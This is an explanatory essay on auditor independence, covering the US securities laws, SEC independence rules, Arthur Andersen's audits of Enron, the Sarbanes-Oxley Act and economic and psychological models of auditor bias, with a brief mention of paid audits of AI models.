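# Auditor Independence: Enron, Arthur Andersen, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and Audits of AI Models

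## What a company audit is and what independence means

In a company audit, accountants from outside the company examine its accounts and publish their opinion of them. The auditors are independent if their own interests and relationships do not bias that opinion. Independence is hard to achieve because the audited company normally chooses and pays its auditors. This arrangement became a national political issue in the United States after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, followed by its auditor, Arthur Andersen. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which still governs the audits of companies listed on US exchanges. Developers of AI models now choose and pay outsiders to examine their systems, which raises the same question about independence.

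### The audit opinion

Each year a listed company publishes financial statements: a balance sheet of what it owns and owes, an income statement, a statement of cash flows and many pages of notes. Management prepares the statements and auditors test them. The auditors write to banks and customers to confirm balances, watch staff count the stock, read contracts, and trace a sample of transactions back to the paperwork, because there are too many to check them all. If they disagree with a figure, they ask management to change it. They then issue a report, which the company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees the securities markets. The SEC's *Accountants' reports and attestation reports* requires auditors to date and sign the report, identify the statements it covers and name the professional standards they followed.

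The most important part of an audit report is the auditors' opinion. In a clean, or unqualified, opinion, the auditors state that the accounts present the company's position and results fairly, in all material respects, under the accepted accounting rules. A misstatement is material if a reasonable investor would care about it. Auditors who object to part of the accounts can qualify their opinion. If they think the accounts are misleading as a whole, they can issue an adverse opinion, and if they could not gather enough evidence, they can decline to give one. Outsiders seldom see these harsher reports on large companies. Most disagreements end in private, with either management changing a number or the auditors accepting it, and a reader of the finished report usually cannot tell which happened.

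Accountants chose the word "opinion" deliberately. *The Securities Acts and Independent Auditors* (Wiesen, 1978) recounts that in the early 1930s they dropped "we certify" from their standard report to make clear that they guaranteed nothing. George O. May, senior partner of Price Waterhouse, told Congress in 1933 that the accounts of a modern business are largely expressions of opinion. Somebody has to judge how fast a factory wears out, or whether a customer will ever pay. May had an interest in saying this, because it limited what investors could blame auditors for, but he was right about the accounts. Independence matters so much in auditing because, where two honest accountants could settle on different figures, it is hard to tell an auditor who leans towards the client from one who sincerely agrees with the client.

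Most of the people who rely on the opinion did not order it. Shareholders, lenders, bond buyers and suppliers use audited accounts to decide whether to trust a company with their money. Nearly half of American households had money in the stock market by 2000, according to the SEC's *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements*, the release that rewrote the agency's independence rules that year. In it, the SEC described an auditor "whose only master is the investing public".

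Shareholders elect a board of directors, which appoints and oversees the managers. The board's audit committee oversees the accounts and the auditor. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, this committee, made up of directors with no other paid role at the company, has hired the auditor of a listed company and set the fee. Before then, management often did so in practice. The SEC's *Strengthening the Commission's Requirements Regarding Auditor Independence*, the 2003 rules that carried out part of the act, relies on audit committees to protect the auditor's independence. Shareholders usually vote on the choice of auditor too, though the vote seldom binds the board. The SEC writes the independence rules and receives the audited accounts, but it doesn't choose the auditor or pay for the audit.

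### How the law came to rely on auditors whom companies pay

Audits were common before federal law required them. In 1932 the New York Stock Exchange began asking companies that applied for a listing to agree to independent audits, and by 1933 about 85 per cent of its listed companies had them, according to Senate testimony. Those companies hired the accountants who audited them, much as they hired their lawyers.

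The Securities Act of 1933, which governs new issues of shares and bonds, nearly broke with this custom, though accounts of the early drafts differ. Wiesen describes a bill under which government auditors would audit the companies that issued securities. The SEC Historical Society's online exhibition *Richard C. Adkerson Gallery on the SEC Role in Accounting Standards Setting* describes drafts that called for audits only where officials doubted a company's filed statements. The final act required audits by independent public or certified accountants.

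Colonel Arthur Carter did the most to bring about the change. He ran the accounting firm Haskins & Sells and was president of New York's society of certified public accountants, so his profession stood to gain the work. He told the Senate banking committee that accountants who had served a company for 20 years knew its books and its pitfalls, and could examine it faster and more cheaply than officials could. When a senator suggested hiring five or six hundred of them for the government, Carter doubted that they would leave private practice and said Washington would need more buildings to house them. The senators had planned to pay for the government's audits out of registration fees, but Wiesen thinks the fees would have covered only very limited audits.

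Independence came up, but in a narrower sense than the modern one. A senator asked whether a company's controller, the employee in charge of its books, was much the same as an auditor. Carter replied that the controller was not independent because he took orders from his superiors. When Senator Alben Barkley asked who audited the auditors, Carter answered, "Our conscience." Senator Robert Reynolds asked "Who pays you?" during an exchange about daily rates, and Carter replied that an accountant cost about $25 a day on average and that a typical company paid $500 to $700 for its audit. No one then asked how taking that money from the company under audit might affect an auditor's judgement.

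The SEC later described the episode more flatteringly, writing in 1958 that the committee had considered "at length" both the value of independent audits and the alternative of government auditors. The SEC Historical Society gives much the same account. Wiesen, who read the transcripts, disagrees. The senators had to hear the 85 per cent figure twice, and the chairman hurried Carter along after fewer than eight pages of testimony. The accountants' professional institute, which published Wiesen's study, had a stake in the conclusion that Congress never expected very much of auditors, but the passages he quotes support his account.

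A year later Congress passed the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which created the SEC and let it require audited annual reports from listed companies. At the hearings Robert Healy, chief counsel of the Federal Trade Commission, said he would like accountants to be licensed and to report to stockholders instead of directors. The chairman replied that the committee already had enough to deal with.

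Under the 1933 act, investors can sue auditors over false statements in the accounts they certified. To avoid liability, auditors must show that they made a reasonable investigation. William O. Douglas, whom Wiesen counts among the act's principal drafters and who later sat on the Supreme Court, wrote in 1933 that the law measured an accountant's duty by his service to investors and not by his relations with his employer. Auditors thus owed a duty to investors but were paid by the companies they audited. Congress kept the existing custom of clients paying their auditors, but these hearings don't prove that lawmakers examined the custom and found it safe. They also don't show that government officials would have done better. Federal examiners already inspected national banks, and Wiesen judges that they had not been very effective.

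### Independence in fact and in appearance

Congress left the SEC to define "independent". Under Rule 2-01 of its accounting regulations, the SEC (2021) does not recognise an accountant as independent if the accountant is not capable of "objective and impartial judgment" on the audit, or if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts and circumstances would conclude that the accountant is not. An auditor is independent in fact if no interest or relationship biases their judgement, and independent in appearance if an informed outsider would see no interest or relationship likely to bias it.

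The requirement that auditors appear independent needs some defence, because it can disqualify people who have done nothing wrong. In its 2000 release, the SEC gave two reasons for it. Nobody can look into an auditor's mind, so a regulator has to go by outward facts. And an audit helps a company raise money only if investors believe the auditor. The Supreme Court had made the second point in 1984, in *United States v. Arthur Young*, when it wrote that accounts must be accurate and that the public must also perceive them as accurate. The SEC limited the requirement to what a reasonable person who has the facts would conclude, so passing suspicions do not count.

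When a doubtful case comes up, the SEC looks first to four principles. It asks whether a relationship or service

- creates a mutual or conflicting interest between auditor and client,
- puts auditors in the position of auditing their own work,
- has them acting as the client's management or employees, or
- makes them advocates for the client.

The SEC originally proposed putting these in the rule itself. Some commenters objected that they were too general to apply, and the SEC moved them to an introductory note, where they remain in the current *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants*. A long list of specific bans on investments, jobs and services follows the note.

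The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants identifies five threats to accountants' judgement in its international ethics code. Accountants must assess how serious each threat is and apply safeguards where it exceeds an acceptable level.

| Threat | What could bend the judgement | Example | Nearest SEC principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | The auditor gains or loses with the client | An audit partner owns the client's shares | No mutual or conflicting interest |
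| Self-review | The auditor judges work that the same firm designed, advised on or carried out | A firm tests an accounting system that its consultants built | No auditing one's own work |
| Advocacy | The auditor has taken the client's side | A firm promotes the client's shares to investors | No advocacy |
| Familiarity | Long or close acquaintance makes the auditor too trusting | The same partner runs the audit for 15 years | None |
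| Intimidation | The client puts pressure on the auditor | A finance chief threatens to replace the firm over a disputed figure | None |

The two lists only partly match. Acting as management is not listed as a separate threat, though an auditor who makes a client's decisions will soon be reviewing their results. Familiarity is not one of the SEC's four principles, but the SEC's specific bans cover some cases of it, such as an auditor with close relatives in a client's accounting department. The SEC accepts ordinary audit fees and writes its rules on that basis, although its principle against mutual or conflicting interests, read literally, would rule out every audit that a client pays for. Auditors want to keep the fee and may have to anger the people who can end it.

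Suppose an audit partner owns $20,000 of her client's shares. She discovers that the company has recorded sales it never made and insists that management remove them, and the share price falls. She was independent in fact, because she acted against her own financial interest. But she was not independent under the SEC's Rule 2-01, which disqualifies an auditor if anyone on the audit has a direct investment in the client, however small the investment and however well that person behaves. The SEC makes an exception for shares she did not seek, such as an inheritance, but she would have to sell them within 30 days of knowing about them and being free to sell. The rule is harsh on her, but it means investors do not need to know anything about her character.

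An audit partner may own no shares in a client, have no relatives there and sell it nothing else, yet admire the chief executive and accept his word on points where he would ask another client for documents. This partner lacks independence in fact, but an investor who looked up every recorded tie would find nothing against him. The reasonable investor in the SEC's test knows all the relevant facts, including how the partner treats this client, but in practice hardly anyone has those facts until somebody reads the audit files, perhaps after the company has failed. Bans on ties would not stop this partner, though they would bar an auditor who owned shares in the client and audited it honestly. How much the bans achieve therefore depends on how much of the bias in auditing comes from ties that a rule can specify, which is an empirical question.

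The SEC was reviewing its independence requirements in 2026. Its chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, plans to start by refreshing staff guidance, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *AIA Conversation with SEC Leaders*. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Auditor Ethics Guidance Ready for a Refresh, SEC Official Says* (2026) reported that he also thinks the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which has inspected auditors since the 2002 act, does not need its own independence rules. A month later he denied that the SEC meant to weaken its standards, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules* (2026).

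### Independence and competence

An auditor can be free of every tie and still miss the fraud. The accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo put independence and competence into one definition in 1981, as part of an argument about audit firms' size and the revenue they earn from clients. She defined audit quality as the probability, as the market assesses it, that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report the breach. Written as a product, it is

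quality = P(auditor finds the breach) × P(auditor reports it, once found).

An auditor needs skill, time and access to the records to find a breach, but must also be willing to displease the client by reporting it, which is why independence matters. The following example has 100 companies, each with one serious misstatement in its accounts, and three kinds of auditor. The percentages are invented.

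| Auditor | Finds | Reports, of those found | Misstatements reported, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled and independent | 90% | 90% | 81 |
| Skilled but beholden to the client | 90% | 10% | 9 |
| Independent but unskilled | 10% | 90% | 9 |

An auditor who finds most misstatements but reports few of them is as useless to investors as an honest one who finds few, but the two need different remedies. If the first auditor finds 90 of 100 misstatements and reports 10 per cent of those, investors learn of 9. Perfect detection would raise that number to 10, while reporting 50 per cent, with detection unchanged, would raise it to 45. Carter's best argument in 1933 was that accountants with long service at a company know its pitfalls, which concerned only the chance of finding a problem.

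In practice, a loss of independence can also make an auditor less likely to discover a problem, because auditors who would rather not find trouble can choose easy tests or accept a thin explanation. This may leave less evidence than suppressing a finding, since the files contain no finding to suppress. DeAngelo defined audit quality as the market assesses it, so her definition includes what outsiders believe about an auditor. This is close to the SEC's concern with whether an auditor appears independent.

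### Self-regulation before 2002

By the late 1970s the profession could answer Barkley's question with more than conscience, because it had arranged for accounting firms to check one another. In 1977 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, the profession's national body, set up a programme under which another accounting firm examined each member firm's procedures, and a selection of its audits, every three years. By 2000 five firms audited most large listed companies: Arthur Andersen, Deloitte & Touche, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers. In practice only another of these five had enough staff to review one of them. The firm under review chose and paid its reviewer, just as a company pays its auditor, and the reviewers knew that they would be reviewed in turn. A Public Oversight Board, most of whose members came from outside the profession, oversaw the programme,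 but the accounting firms funded it and it had no power to punish them. In January 2002, weeks after Enron's bankruptcy, the board voted to close itself down.

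## How Arthur Andersen audited Enron

Houston-based Enron filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001. It was then the seventh-largest listed company in the United States and had reported revenue of about $100 billion for 2000. Arthur Andersen had given clean opinions on its accounts for 1997 to 2000. Less than a month before the bankruptcy, Enron announced it would restate those accounts, which cut its reported profits for the four years by $508 million, or about a fifth.

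Most of what outsiders know about Andersen's audits of Enron comes from two investigations. *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002) examines Enron's deals with partnerships that its own employees ran. All three men sat on Enron's board, though William Powers, a law school dean, and Raymond Troubh joined only after the scandal broke. They could not compel anyone to talk. *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which did have that power, draws on subpoenaed documents and interviews with 13 past and present directors.

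### What Andersen did for Enron

For 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Investors could see these figures because the SEC had just begun requiring listed companies to disclose them. The $27 million covered consulting and tax advice, but also some tasks that companies ordinarily give to their auditor.

In the mid-1990s Enron also outsourced its internal audit to Andersen. An internal audit checks a company's controls and records on behalf of its managers. Many of Enron's internal auditors became Andersen employees. When Andersen's outside auditors then assessed whether Enron's controls were sound, they were reviewing their own firm's work. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations blamed Enron's directors for allowing Andersen to do internal auditing and consulting alongside the outside audit.

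Between 1997 and 2001 Andersen billed Enron $5.7 million, on top of its regular audit fees, for advice on deals with three partnerships, Chewco, LJM1 and LJM2. Andrew Fastow, Enron's chief financial officer, ran the two LJM partnerships while his staff negotiated with them on Enron's behalf. Michael Kopper, who worked for Fastow, ran Chewco. The sum was small compared with fees of $52 million a year, but Andersen earned it by helping Enron structure and account for deals that Andersen then audited.

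### How Chewco kept debt off the balance sheet

Enron grew in the 1990s by investing in power plants, pipelines and new businesses that would take years to produce cash. It also needed a good credit rating for its energy trading, and more debt on the balance sheet would have threatened that rating. Its managers therefore moved assets and debts into special purpose entities, which are companies or partnerships set up for one narrow task.

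A company normally has to consolidate an entity it controls, which means adding the entity's assets and debts to its own. By the late 1990s accountants accepted that a company could leave out a special purpose entity if an independent owner controlled the entity, invested at least 3 per cent of its capital and kept that money at risk throughout. As the Los Angeles Times (2002) explained the rule, if an entity had $100 million in capital, an outsider had to own at least $3 million of its equity. A bank could lend the other $97 million, and the company behind the entity would report none of that debt. The 3 per cent figure came from the SEC's staff, who regarded it as a minimum that might be too low for a risky deal. An investment did not count as at risk if someone had guaranteed the investor against losing it.

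Chewco failed this test. In 1993 Enron and CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, formed an investment partnership called JEDI. Because they controlled it jointly, Enron kept JEDI's debt off its own balance sheet. In November 1997 Enron agreed to buy out CalPERS for $383 million, hoping that the fund would join a larger partnership. Enron then needed a new independent partner to avoid consolidating JEDI. Its finance staff could find no outside investors, so they created Chewco to take over CalPERS's stake.

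Chewco raised the money in three parts. Barclays Bank lent it $240 million, which Enron guaranteed, and JEDI itself advanced $132 million. The last $11.5 million, almost exactly 3 per cent of the total, was meant to be the independent equity. Kopper put in about $125,000 of it. Barclays provided the other $11.4 million through two shell companies, under documents that let the bank treat the money as a loan while Enron treated it as equity. Powers and colleagues say this practice was not unusual at the time.

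But Barclays also wanted security, and on 30 December 1997 JEDI wired it $6.6 million in cash as collateral, which left at most $4.9 million at risk, about 1.3 per cent of Chewco's capital. Chewco therefore did not qualify, and because JEDI's treatment depended on Chewco's, JEDI did not qualify either. Enron should therefore have reported another $711 million of debt for 1997, and between $561 million and $685 million more for each of the next three years.

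Enron's records show that Andersen charged $80,000 to review the deal in 1997. Joseph Berardino, Andersen's chief executive, told Congress in December 2001 that the auditors had known that $11.4 million came from a large financial institution and had concluded that Chewco passed the test. He said nobody had told them about the collateral. According to the working papers that Powers and his colleagues saw, however, Andersen knew that JEDI had paid Chewco $16.6 million in December 1997, and had traced the cash to JEDI's records. The $6.6 million in collateral came out of that payment. The committee could not establish how far the auditors had followed the money, or whether they should have found the collateral.

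### Why the Raptor hedges failed

Enron also owned shares in young companies and had to report changes in their value as profits or losses each quarter. In 2000 it set up four entities, the Raptors, to protect its profits against a fall in the value of these investments. In a real hedge, a company pays an outsider to bear the loss if an investment falls. Enron instead supplied most of the Raptors' capital, mainly as its own shares and contracts to receive them.

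In a simplified example, a company owns a $100 million stake in a start-up. The company gives an entity $100 million of its own shares, an outside partnership adds $4 million in cash, and the entity promises to cover any loss on the stake. The stake then loses $80 million in value.

| $ million | The company's own shares hold their value | The company's own shares fall by 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Entity owes the company | 80 | 80 |
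| Company shares held by the entity | 100 | 40 |
| Outsider's cash | 4 | 4 |
| Entity can pay | 80 | 44 |
| Loss the company must report | 0 | 36 |

In the first case the company reports no loss, but most of the money it recovers comes from shares that it contributed itself. Its shareholders have lost nearly all of the $80 million, and the accounts don't show this. In the second case the start-up and the company's shares fall together. The entity can't pay in full, and the hidden loss begins to appear when the company is already in trouble.

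The real Raptors were weaker than this. LJM2 put $30 million into each one as the outside equity, but under an unwritten understanding it got about $40 million back from each before any hedging could begin. Enron paid the first Raptor $41 million for an option that would gain value only if Enron's share price fell, and the Raptor passed the money on to LJM2. Fastow told LJM2's investors that they had already received their capital back and were no longer exposed to the hedges. The third Raptor was supposed to cover Enron's losses on its shares in a company called New Power, but the Raptor's own assets were mostly New Power shares, so every fall in their price increased what it owed and reduced what it could pay.

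Enron reported pre-tax earnings of $650 million for the second half of 2000, more than 80 per cent of which came from the Raptors. By December two of the four Raptors owed Enron more than their assets were worth. Enron's accountants, working with Andersen, had the Raptors guarantee one another's debts for 45 days, which carried them past the end of the year. In March 2001 Enron promised them more of its own shares, which let it report a loss of $36.6 million for the quarter instead of $504 million. Its share price kept falling, and in September Enron closed the Raptors. On 16 October it announced an after-tax charge of $544 million and a $1.2 billion reduction in shareholders' equity. Powers and colleagues calculated that Enron had reported about $1.5 billion in pre-tax earnings from the third quarter of 2000 to the third quarter of 2001, excluding the charge for closing the Raptors, and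 would have reported $429 million without them.

Andersen was much more involved in the Raptors than in Chewco. Its accountants helped to design the Raptors, advised on them until Enron shut them down and billed about $1.3 million for the work. They also imposed some conditions, such as making Enron recalculate the 3 per cent each time a Raptor took on a new hedge. But by then the outside investor had taken its money out, and the recalculation tested only the form of the deal. The committee concluded that Andersen's accountants had been in a position to understand every critical feature of the Raptors.

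### What Andersen knew

The auditors warned Enron's directors about its accounting, but in a way that made it easy for the directors to do nothing. On 7 February 1999 David Duncan, the lead partner on the audit, and three colleagues met the board's audit committee in London. They handed out a one-page risk rating of parts of Enron's accounting, in which each item had at least one "H", for high. In his own copy of the talking points, Duncan wrote that Andersen was "on board" with all the practices but that many "push limits". A lawyer for Thomas Bauer, another partner on the audit, later told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that the auditors had told the committee this. Andersen did not recommend any changes, and no director asked for any.

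The auditors gave similar briefings once or twice a year until 2001. Robert Jaedicke, a former accounting professor who chaired the audit committee, testified that he had known the transactions were risky but did not recall hearing that they pushed limits. He said that when directors asked Andersen about the transactions, it usually answered that it was comfortable with them. He also said that Enron paid Andersen "pretty hefty fees" to be involved in the deals from the beginning so that the accounting would be right. When managers proposed the first Raptor in May 2000, their slides listed accounting scrutiny as a risk and Andersen's review as one of the factors reducing it. Andersen's involvement in the deals thus reassured the directors, even though it made the auditor less independent.

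Partners were blunter inside Andersen, which placed Enron in the highest risk category in its yearly assessments for 1999 and 2000 and gave "Form over substance transactions" as one reason. On 5 February 2001, 14 senior partners, some from outside Houston, met to decide whether to keep the client. According to an email written the next day, they discussed Fastow's conflict of interest, the size of the LJM deals and Enron's dependence on such deals to meet its financial targets. They also discussed whether Andersen's fees, which they thought could foreseeably reach $100 million a year, might look like a threat to independence. They concluded that the kind of work mattered more than the size of the fees and that Andersen had the people and procedures to manage the risk, and they kept Enron as a client.

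A week later Duncan told the audit committee that Andersen had reviewed the disclosures about related-party deals and would issue a clean opinion. According to Powers and colleagues, he did not mention his colleagues' reservations about the deals. The directors had heard the general warnings but not these specific doubts, which might have alarmed them more.

Carl Bass belonged to Andersen's Professional Standards Group, the experts at headquarters whom partners consulted on hard accounting questions. He had objected to some of Enron's accounting, including its treatment of an LJM deal in 1999, and the Houston partners had overruled him. Enron's managers complained about him, and in March 2001 Andersen took him off Enron matters. The hearing record of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations includes papers on both his removal and Andersen's decision to keep Enron as a client. A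 client that can get rid of the auditor's internal critic has power over the audit even if it never mentions fees, though a firm can have good reasons to replace an expert who gets on badly with a client.

The files on the Raptors also misrepresented internal advice. In December 2000 the Houston team wrote in a memo that it had consulted two partners in Chicago about the 45-day guarantee, which Andersen then accepted. On 12 October 2001, after the Raptors had closed, somebody amended the memo to say that the Chicago partners had advised against it. If the later version is right, Andersen's experts identified the problem in time and the Houston team went ahead anyway.

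### Dependence in the firm, the office and the partner

Andersen's worldwide revenue was about $9.3 billion in its 2001 financial year. The $52 million in fees from Enron was about 0.6 per cent of that, and even $100 million would have been only 1.1 per cent. Andersen therefore had far more to lose from a scandal than from losing Enron as a client.

The accounting scholar Jere Francis estimated that Enron provided around 2 per cent of Andersen's US revenue from listed clients, but more than 35 per cent of the Houston office's. Duncan had led the work for Enron worldwide since 1997, and the company accounted for practically all of the client fees he was responsible for. Losing Enron would have had little effect on the firm as a whole, but the Houston office would have had to find other work for many of its staff, and Duncan would have lost most of what made him valuable to the partnership.

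Which share matters depends on who makes the decisions. The lead partner hears management's explanations first, chooses which questions to send to headquarters and writes down the answers. The firm's leaders may want to protect its reputation and still approve bad accounting, because most of what they know comes from the partner. Andersen also let the partner in charge overrule the Professional Standards Group, which left the final decision with the person who depended most on the client.

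The memo about the 45-day guarantee fits this account well. The meeting of 14 partners fits it less well, because several of them did not depend on Enron and had heard enough to be uneasy. The email about their discussion does not show what persuaded them. Duncan's team may have reassured them, or they may have misjudged the risk. The prospect of $100 million a year may also have impressed even those whose pay did not depend on Houston.

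### Rival explanations

Andersen's defenders blamed Enron. In the Los Angeles Times' *Internal Report Cites Extensive Abuse at Enron*, an Andersen spokesman called the Powers committee's conclusions "extremely self-serving" and repeated Berardino's testimony that Enron had withheld vital information about Chewco. Andersen (2002) pointed out that Enron's board had approved the use of special purpose entities and waived its ethics rules so that Fastow could run the LJM partnerships. Andersen's lawyers told Senate investigators that the firm had meant its briefings to the audit committee as warnings. Former Andersen staff have continued to make much the same case, often adding that very few of the firm's people worked on Enron.

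The defence is strongest on Chewco. If nobody showed the auditors the agreement about the collateral, they lacked the fact that decided whether Chewco met the 3 per cent test. Fastow gave more evidence of deception in 2006, when he testified at the trial of Enron's former chief executives that he and the chief accounting officer had kept a secret list of promises to protect the LJM partnerships from losses. Such promises would have meant that the partnerships' money was not at risk, and the auditors could not test promises they did not know about. The defence is much weaker on the Raptors, because Andersen had helped to build them and knew that they held mostly Enron's own shares.

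Some of the failures look like plain incompetence. Berardino admitted that Andersen had been wrong in 1999 when it accepted the entity behind an early LJM1 hedge, and Enron had to take $95 million off its profit for that year. The error with the Raptors was even simpler. Enron had given them shares in exchange for promissory notes and counted the notes as equity, which overstated its equity by $1 billion. Accounting rules do not ordinarily let a company treat an unpaid promise to buy its shares as new capital. Enron's accountants said Andersen had approved the larger part of these entries, though Andersen apparently disputed this. The auditors made Enron reverse the entries in September 2001. An auditor can make a mistake like that without corrupted judgement, although people who want a deal to work may check it less carefully.

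Permissive accounting rules gave Enron room to do all this. A company could guarantee nearly all of an entity's debt and still leave it off the balance sheet if an outsider put up 3 per cent. In 2003 the accounting standard-setters tightened the test and presumed that less than 10 per cent was too little. But the rules explain less than Andersen's defenders would like, because Enron broke even the permissive ones. Powers and colleagues listed seven ways in which the Raptors appeared to violate accounting rules or raised serious questions under them. Their accounting advice came from Deloitte & Touche, which competed with Andersen but had no obvious reason to invent the problems.

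Of the threats to Andersen's independence, self-review is the best documented. Andersen's accountants helped design the Raptors and then had to decide whether the design was acceptable. Objecting in 2001 would have meant telling Enron that their own earlier advice was wrong, and perhaps that its published accounts needed correcting. They reversed several judgements, but only as the deals were failing. The evidence on fees is more circumstantial. Enron paid a great deal, partners discussed how much more it might pay, and Andersen removed a critic whom Enron disliked. This is what one would expect if dependence on Enron's fees had biased the auditors' judgement, but Andersen would have collected the same fees if its partners had sincerely believed in the accounting.

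The two cases also differ on the two parts of Linda DeAngelo's definition of audit quality, discovering a breach and reporting it. Andersen's auditors apparently did not discover the breach in Chewco. They had the facts about the Raptors and did not object, so better detection would have helped much less there. It is reasonable to conclude that Enron deceived Andersen about some deals and that Andersen's own involvement damaged its judgement about others. We cannot tell from Enron alone how much of that damage came from the audit fee, from consulting or from long familiarity, because all three were present at once.

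The evidence has gaps. Andersen let the Powers committee see only some of its working papers and would not let it interview the auditors. Andersen's spokesman said the committee had rebuffed the firm's offers of information. Fastow refused to answer most questions. Duncan did not make himself available to the Senate subcommittee to explain his notes. Several witnesses were facing lawsuits or prosecution and had reasons to blame one another.

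### The prosecution and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Andersen staff had destroyed some of the missing evidence. On 12 October 2001 a lawyer at Andersen suggested reminding the Enron team of the firm's policy on keeping and discarding documents. The SEC began asking Enron about the LJM deals a few days later. On 23 October Duncan called an urgent meeting in Houston, after which staff shredded large quantities of Enron documents and deleted computer files. They stopped only in November, when the SEC served Andersen with a subpoena. In January 2002 Andersen disclosed the destruction, blamed Duncan for it and dismissed him. Duncan said he too had received the reminder about the policy.

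In March 2002 the Justice Department charged Andersen with obstruction of justice. Duncan pleaded guilty and testified against his former firm. A jury in Houston convicted Andersen on 15 June. Several jurors told reporters afterwards that they had relied less on the shredding than on the in-house lawyer's advice to alter a memo in which Duncan recorded his objections to Enron's press release of 16 October. Andersen agreed to stop auditing listed companies by the end of August.

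In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned Andersen's conviction. The law made it a crime to "corruptly" persuade others to withhold or destroy documents to keep them from an official proceeding. The trial judge had told jurors they could convict even if Andersen honestly believed its conduct was lawful. The justices held that the law required consciousness of wrongdoing. They also held that the instructions wrongly let the jury convict without linking the destruction to a particular proceeding that Andersen had in mind. Prosecutors did not try the firm again, and Duncan later withdrew his guilty plea. The Court did not find that Andersen had behaved properly, and the jury had not judged the firm's audits because the charge concerned only documents.

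The House passed a reform bill in April 2002, and the Senate banking committee approved a stricter one in mid-June. The Enron scandal had thus led to substantial progress on reform before the next scandal, though many people in Washington expected the stricter bill to stall. When the Congressional Research Service (2002) compared the two bills in July, it still treated it as an open question whether consulting had compromised Andersen's independence.

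On 25 June 2002 WorldCom, a telephone company that Andersen had also audited, announced that it had recorded more than $3.8 billion of ordinary running costs as investments. This made its profits look larger, because a company spreads the cost of an investment over several years. The scheme was far cruder than Enron's and needed no special purpose entities. WorldCom's announcement made it harder to dismiss Enron as an exceptional company with unusually complicated accounts. The Senate passed its bill by 97 votes to none on 15 July. Ten days later both chambers approved a final version that mostly followed the Senate bill, with three members voting against. President George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on 30 July.

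## When the audited company pays the auditor

An auditor who finds a serious misstatement can insist on correcting it and risk losing the client, or stay silent and risk exposure. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor independence, 'low balling', and disclosure regulation*, explained what an auditor loses when a client dismisses it, even where audit firms compete hard and make only ordinary profits. Her argument leads to a simple condition for when silence is more profitable. Several psychologists think few auditors face the choice so plainly, because those who favour a client usually believe their own conclusions. If so, heavier penalties would do little to correct their judgement, though they should still deter auditors who knowingly hide a misstatement.

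### What an auditor loses with a client

Auditors spend much of their first year with a new client learning how it keeps its books and where errors are likely. A firm that already knows this can do the next audit more cheaply than a newcomer. Skinner and Srinivasan, in *Audit quality and auditor reputation*, count the loss of this knowledge and the search for a new auditor as costs of switching. Because of these costs, the current auditor can charge more than it spends on the audit without losing the client. Economists call the difference a quasi-rent, meaning the income from a client minus the costs the auditor would avoid by dropping that client.

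Suppose an audit costs the incumbent auditor $8 million a year, and hiring a newcomer would cost the company the equivalent of $10 million a year, including the costs of switching. The incumbent can charge just under $10 million and earn a quasi-rent of about $2 million a year.

Rival firms can foresee this income, so they compete for new clients by offering the first audits below cost, which accountants call low-balling. If they bid hard enough, the winner's initial discount cancels out its later gains, and it earns only a normal return over the whole engagement. But once it has given the discount, dismissal would cost it all the income still to come. DeAngelo concluded that this future income threatens independence and that the discount does not, because it is already spent. However, people do not always ignore money they have already spent, and Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in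 *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, cite some evidence that low-balling makes auditors more willing to go along with a client.

If the company is sure to dismiss an auditor who reports the misstatement, and sure to keep one who does not, silence pays when

present value of future quasi-rents > probability of exposure × loss on exposure.

The loss on exposure includes damages, fines and the other clients who leave. Present value accounts for money being worth less the later it arrives. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, $1 a year for ten years is worth (1 − 1.1⁻¹⁰) / 0.1, or about $6.14, today.

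| | Audit only | Audit and consulting |
|---|---|---|
| Income above avoidable costs, per year | $2 million | $5 million |
| Present value over ten years at 10% | $12.3 million | $30.7 million |
| Loss on exposure | $100 million | $100 million |
| Silence pays if the chance of exposure is below | about 12% | about 31% |

The second column adds $3 million a year of consulting profit. This raises the threshold even if the consultants never work on the accounts, because a dissatisfied client can take away the consulting work as well as the audit.

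These figures are invented, and no auditor knows the chance of exposure so precisely, but the condition still helps show what a reform would change. For example, if reporting the misstatement led to dismissal only half the time, the auditor would expect to lose $6.1 million by reporting it, and would be better off financially staying silent only if the chance of exposure were below about 6 per cent. The risk of dismissal is real, as Moore and colleagues cite studies in which companies became more likely to change auditors after a critical report. But they acknowledge that researchers have only indirect evidence that the power to hire and fire auditors makes audits worse.

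Silence may also pay a partner who depends on one client, as Andersen's lead partner on Enron did, when it could ruin the firm.

### Bias without a decision to deceive

*The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, a 1997 article by Max Bazerman, Kimberly Morgan and George Loewenstein in MIT Sloan Management Review, argues that bias usually affects auditors while they are weighing the evidence, without their noticing. It rejects the assumption that auditors first reach a correct judgement and then decide whether to report it. It also argues that the case DeAngelo describes, in which the auditor knows that the accounts are wrong, is very rare.

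Their main evidence was a series of experiments that Loewenstein had run with other researchers, based on a lawsuit over a collision between a car and a motorcycle. The researchers gave all participants the same depositions, police reports and doctors' reports, and assigned each of them to play the plaintiff or the defendant. Each pair tried to agree on a settlement. If they failed, both paid substantial penalties, and an impartial judge's earlier ruling on the case set the amount. Before negotiating, each participant privately predicted the judge's award. Plaintiffs predicted much higher awards than defendants, and pairs whose predictions differed more were less likely to settle.

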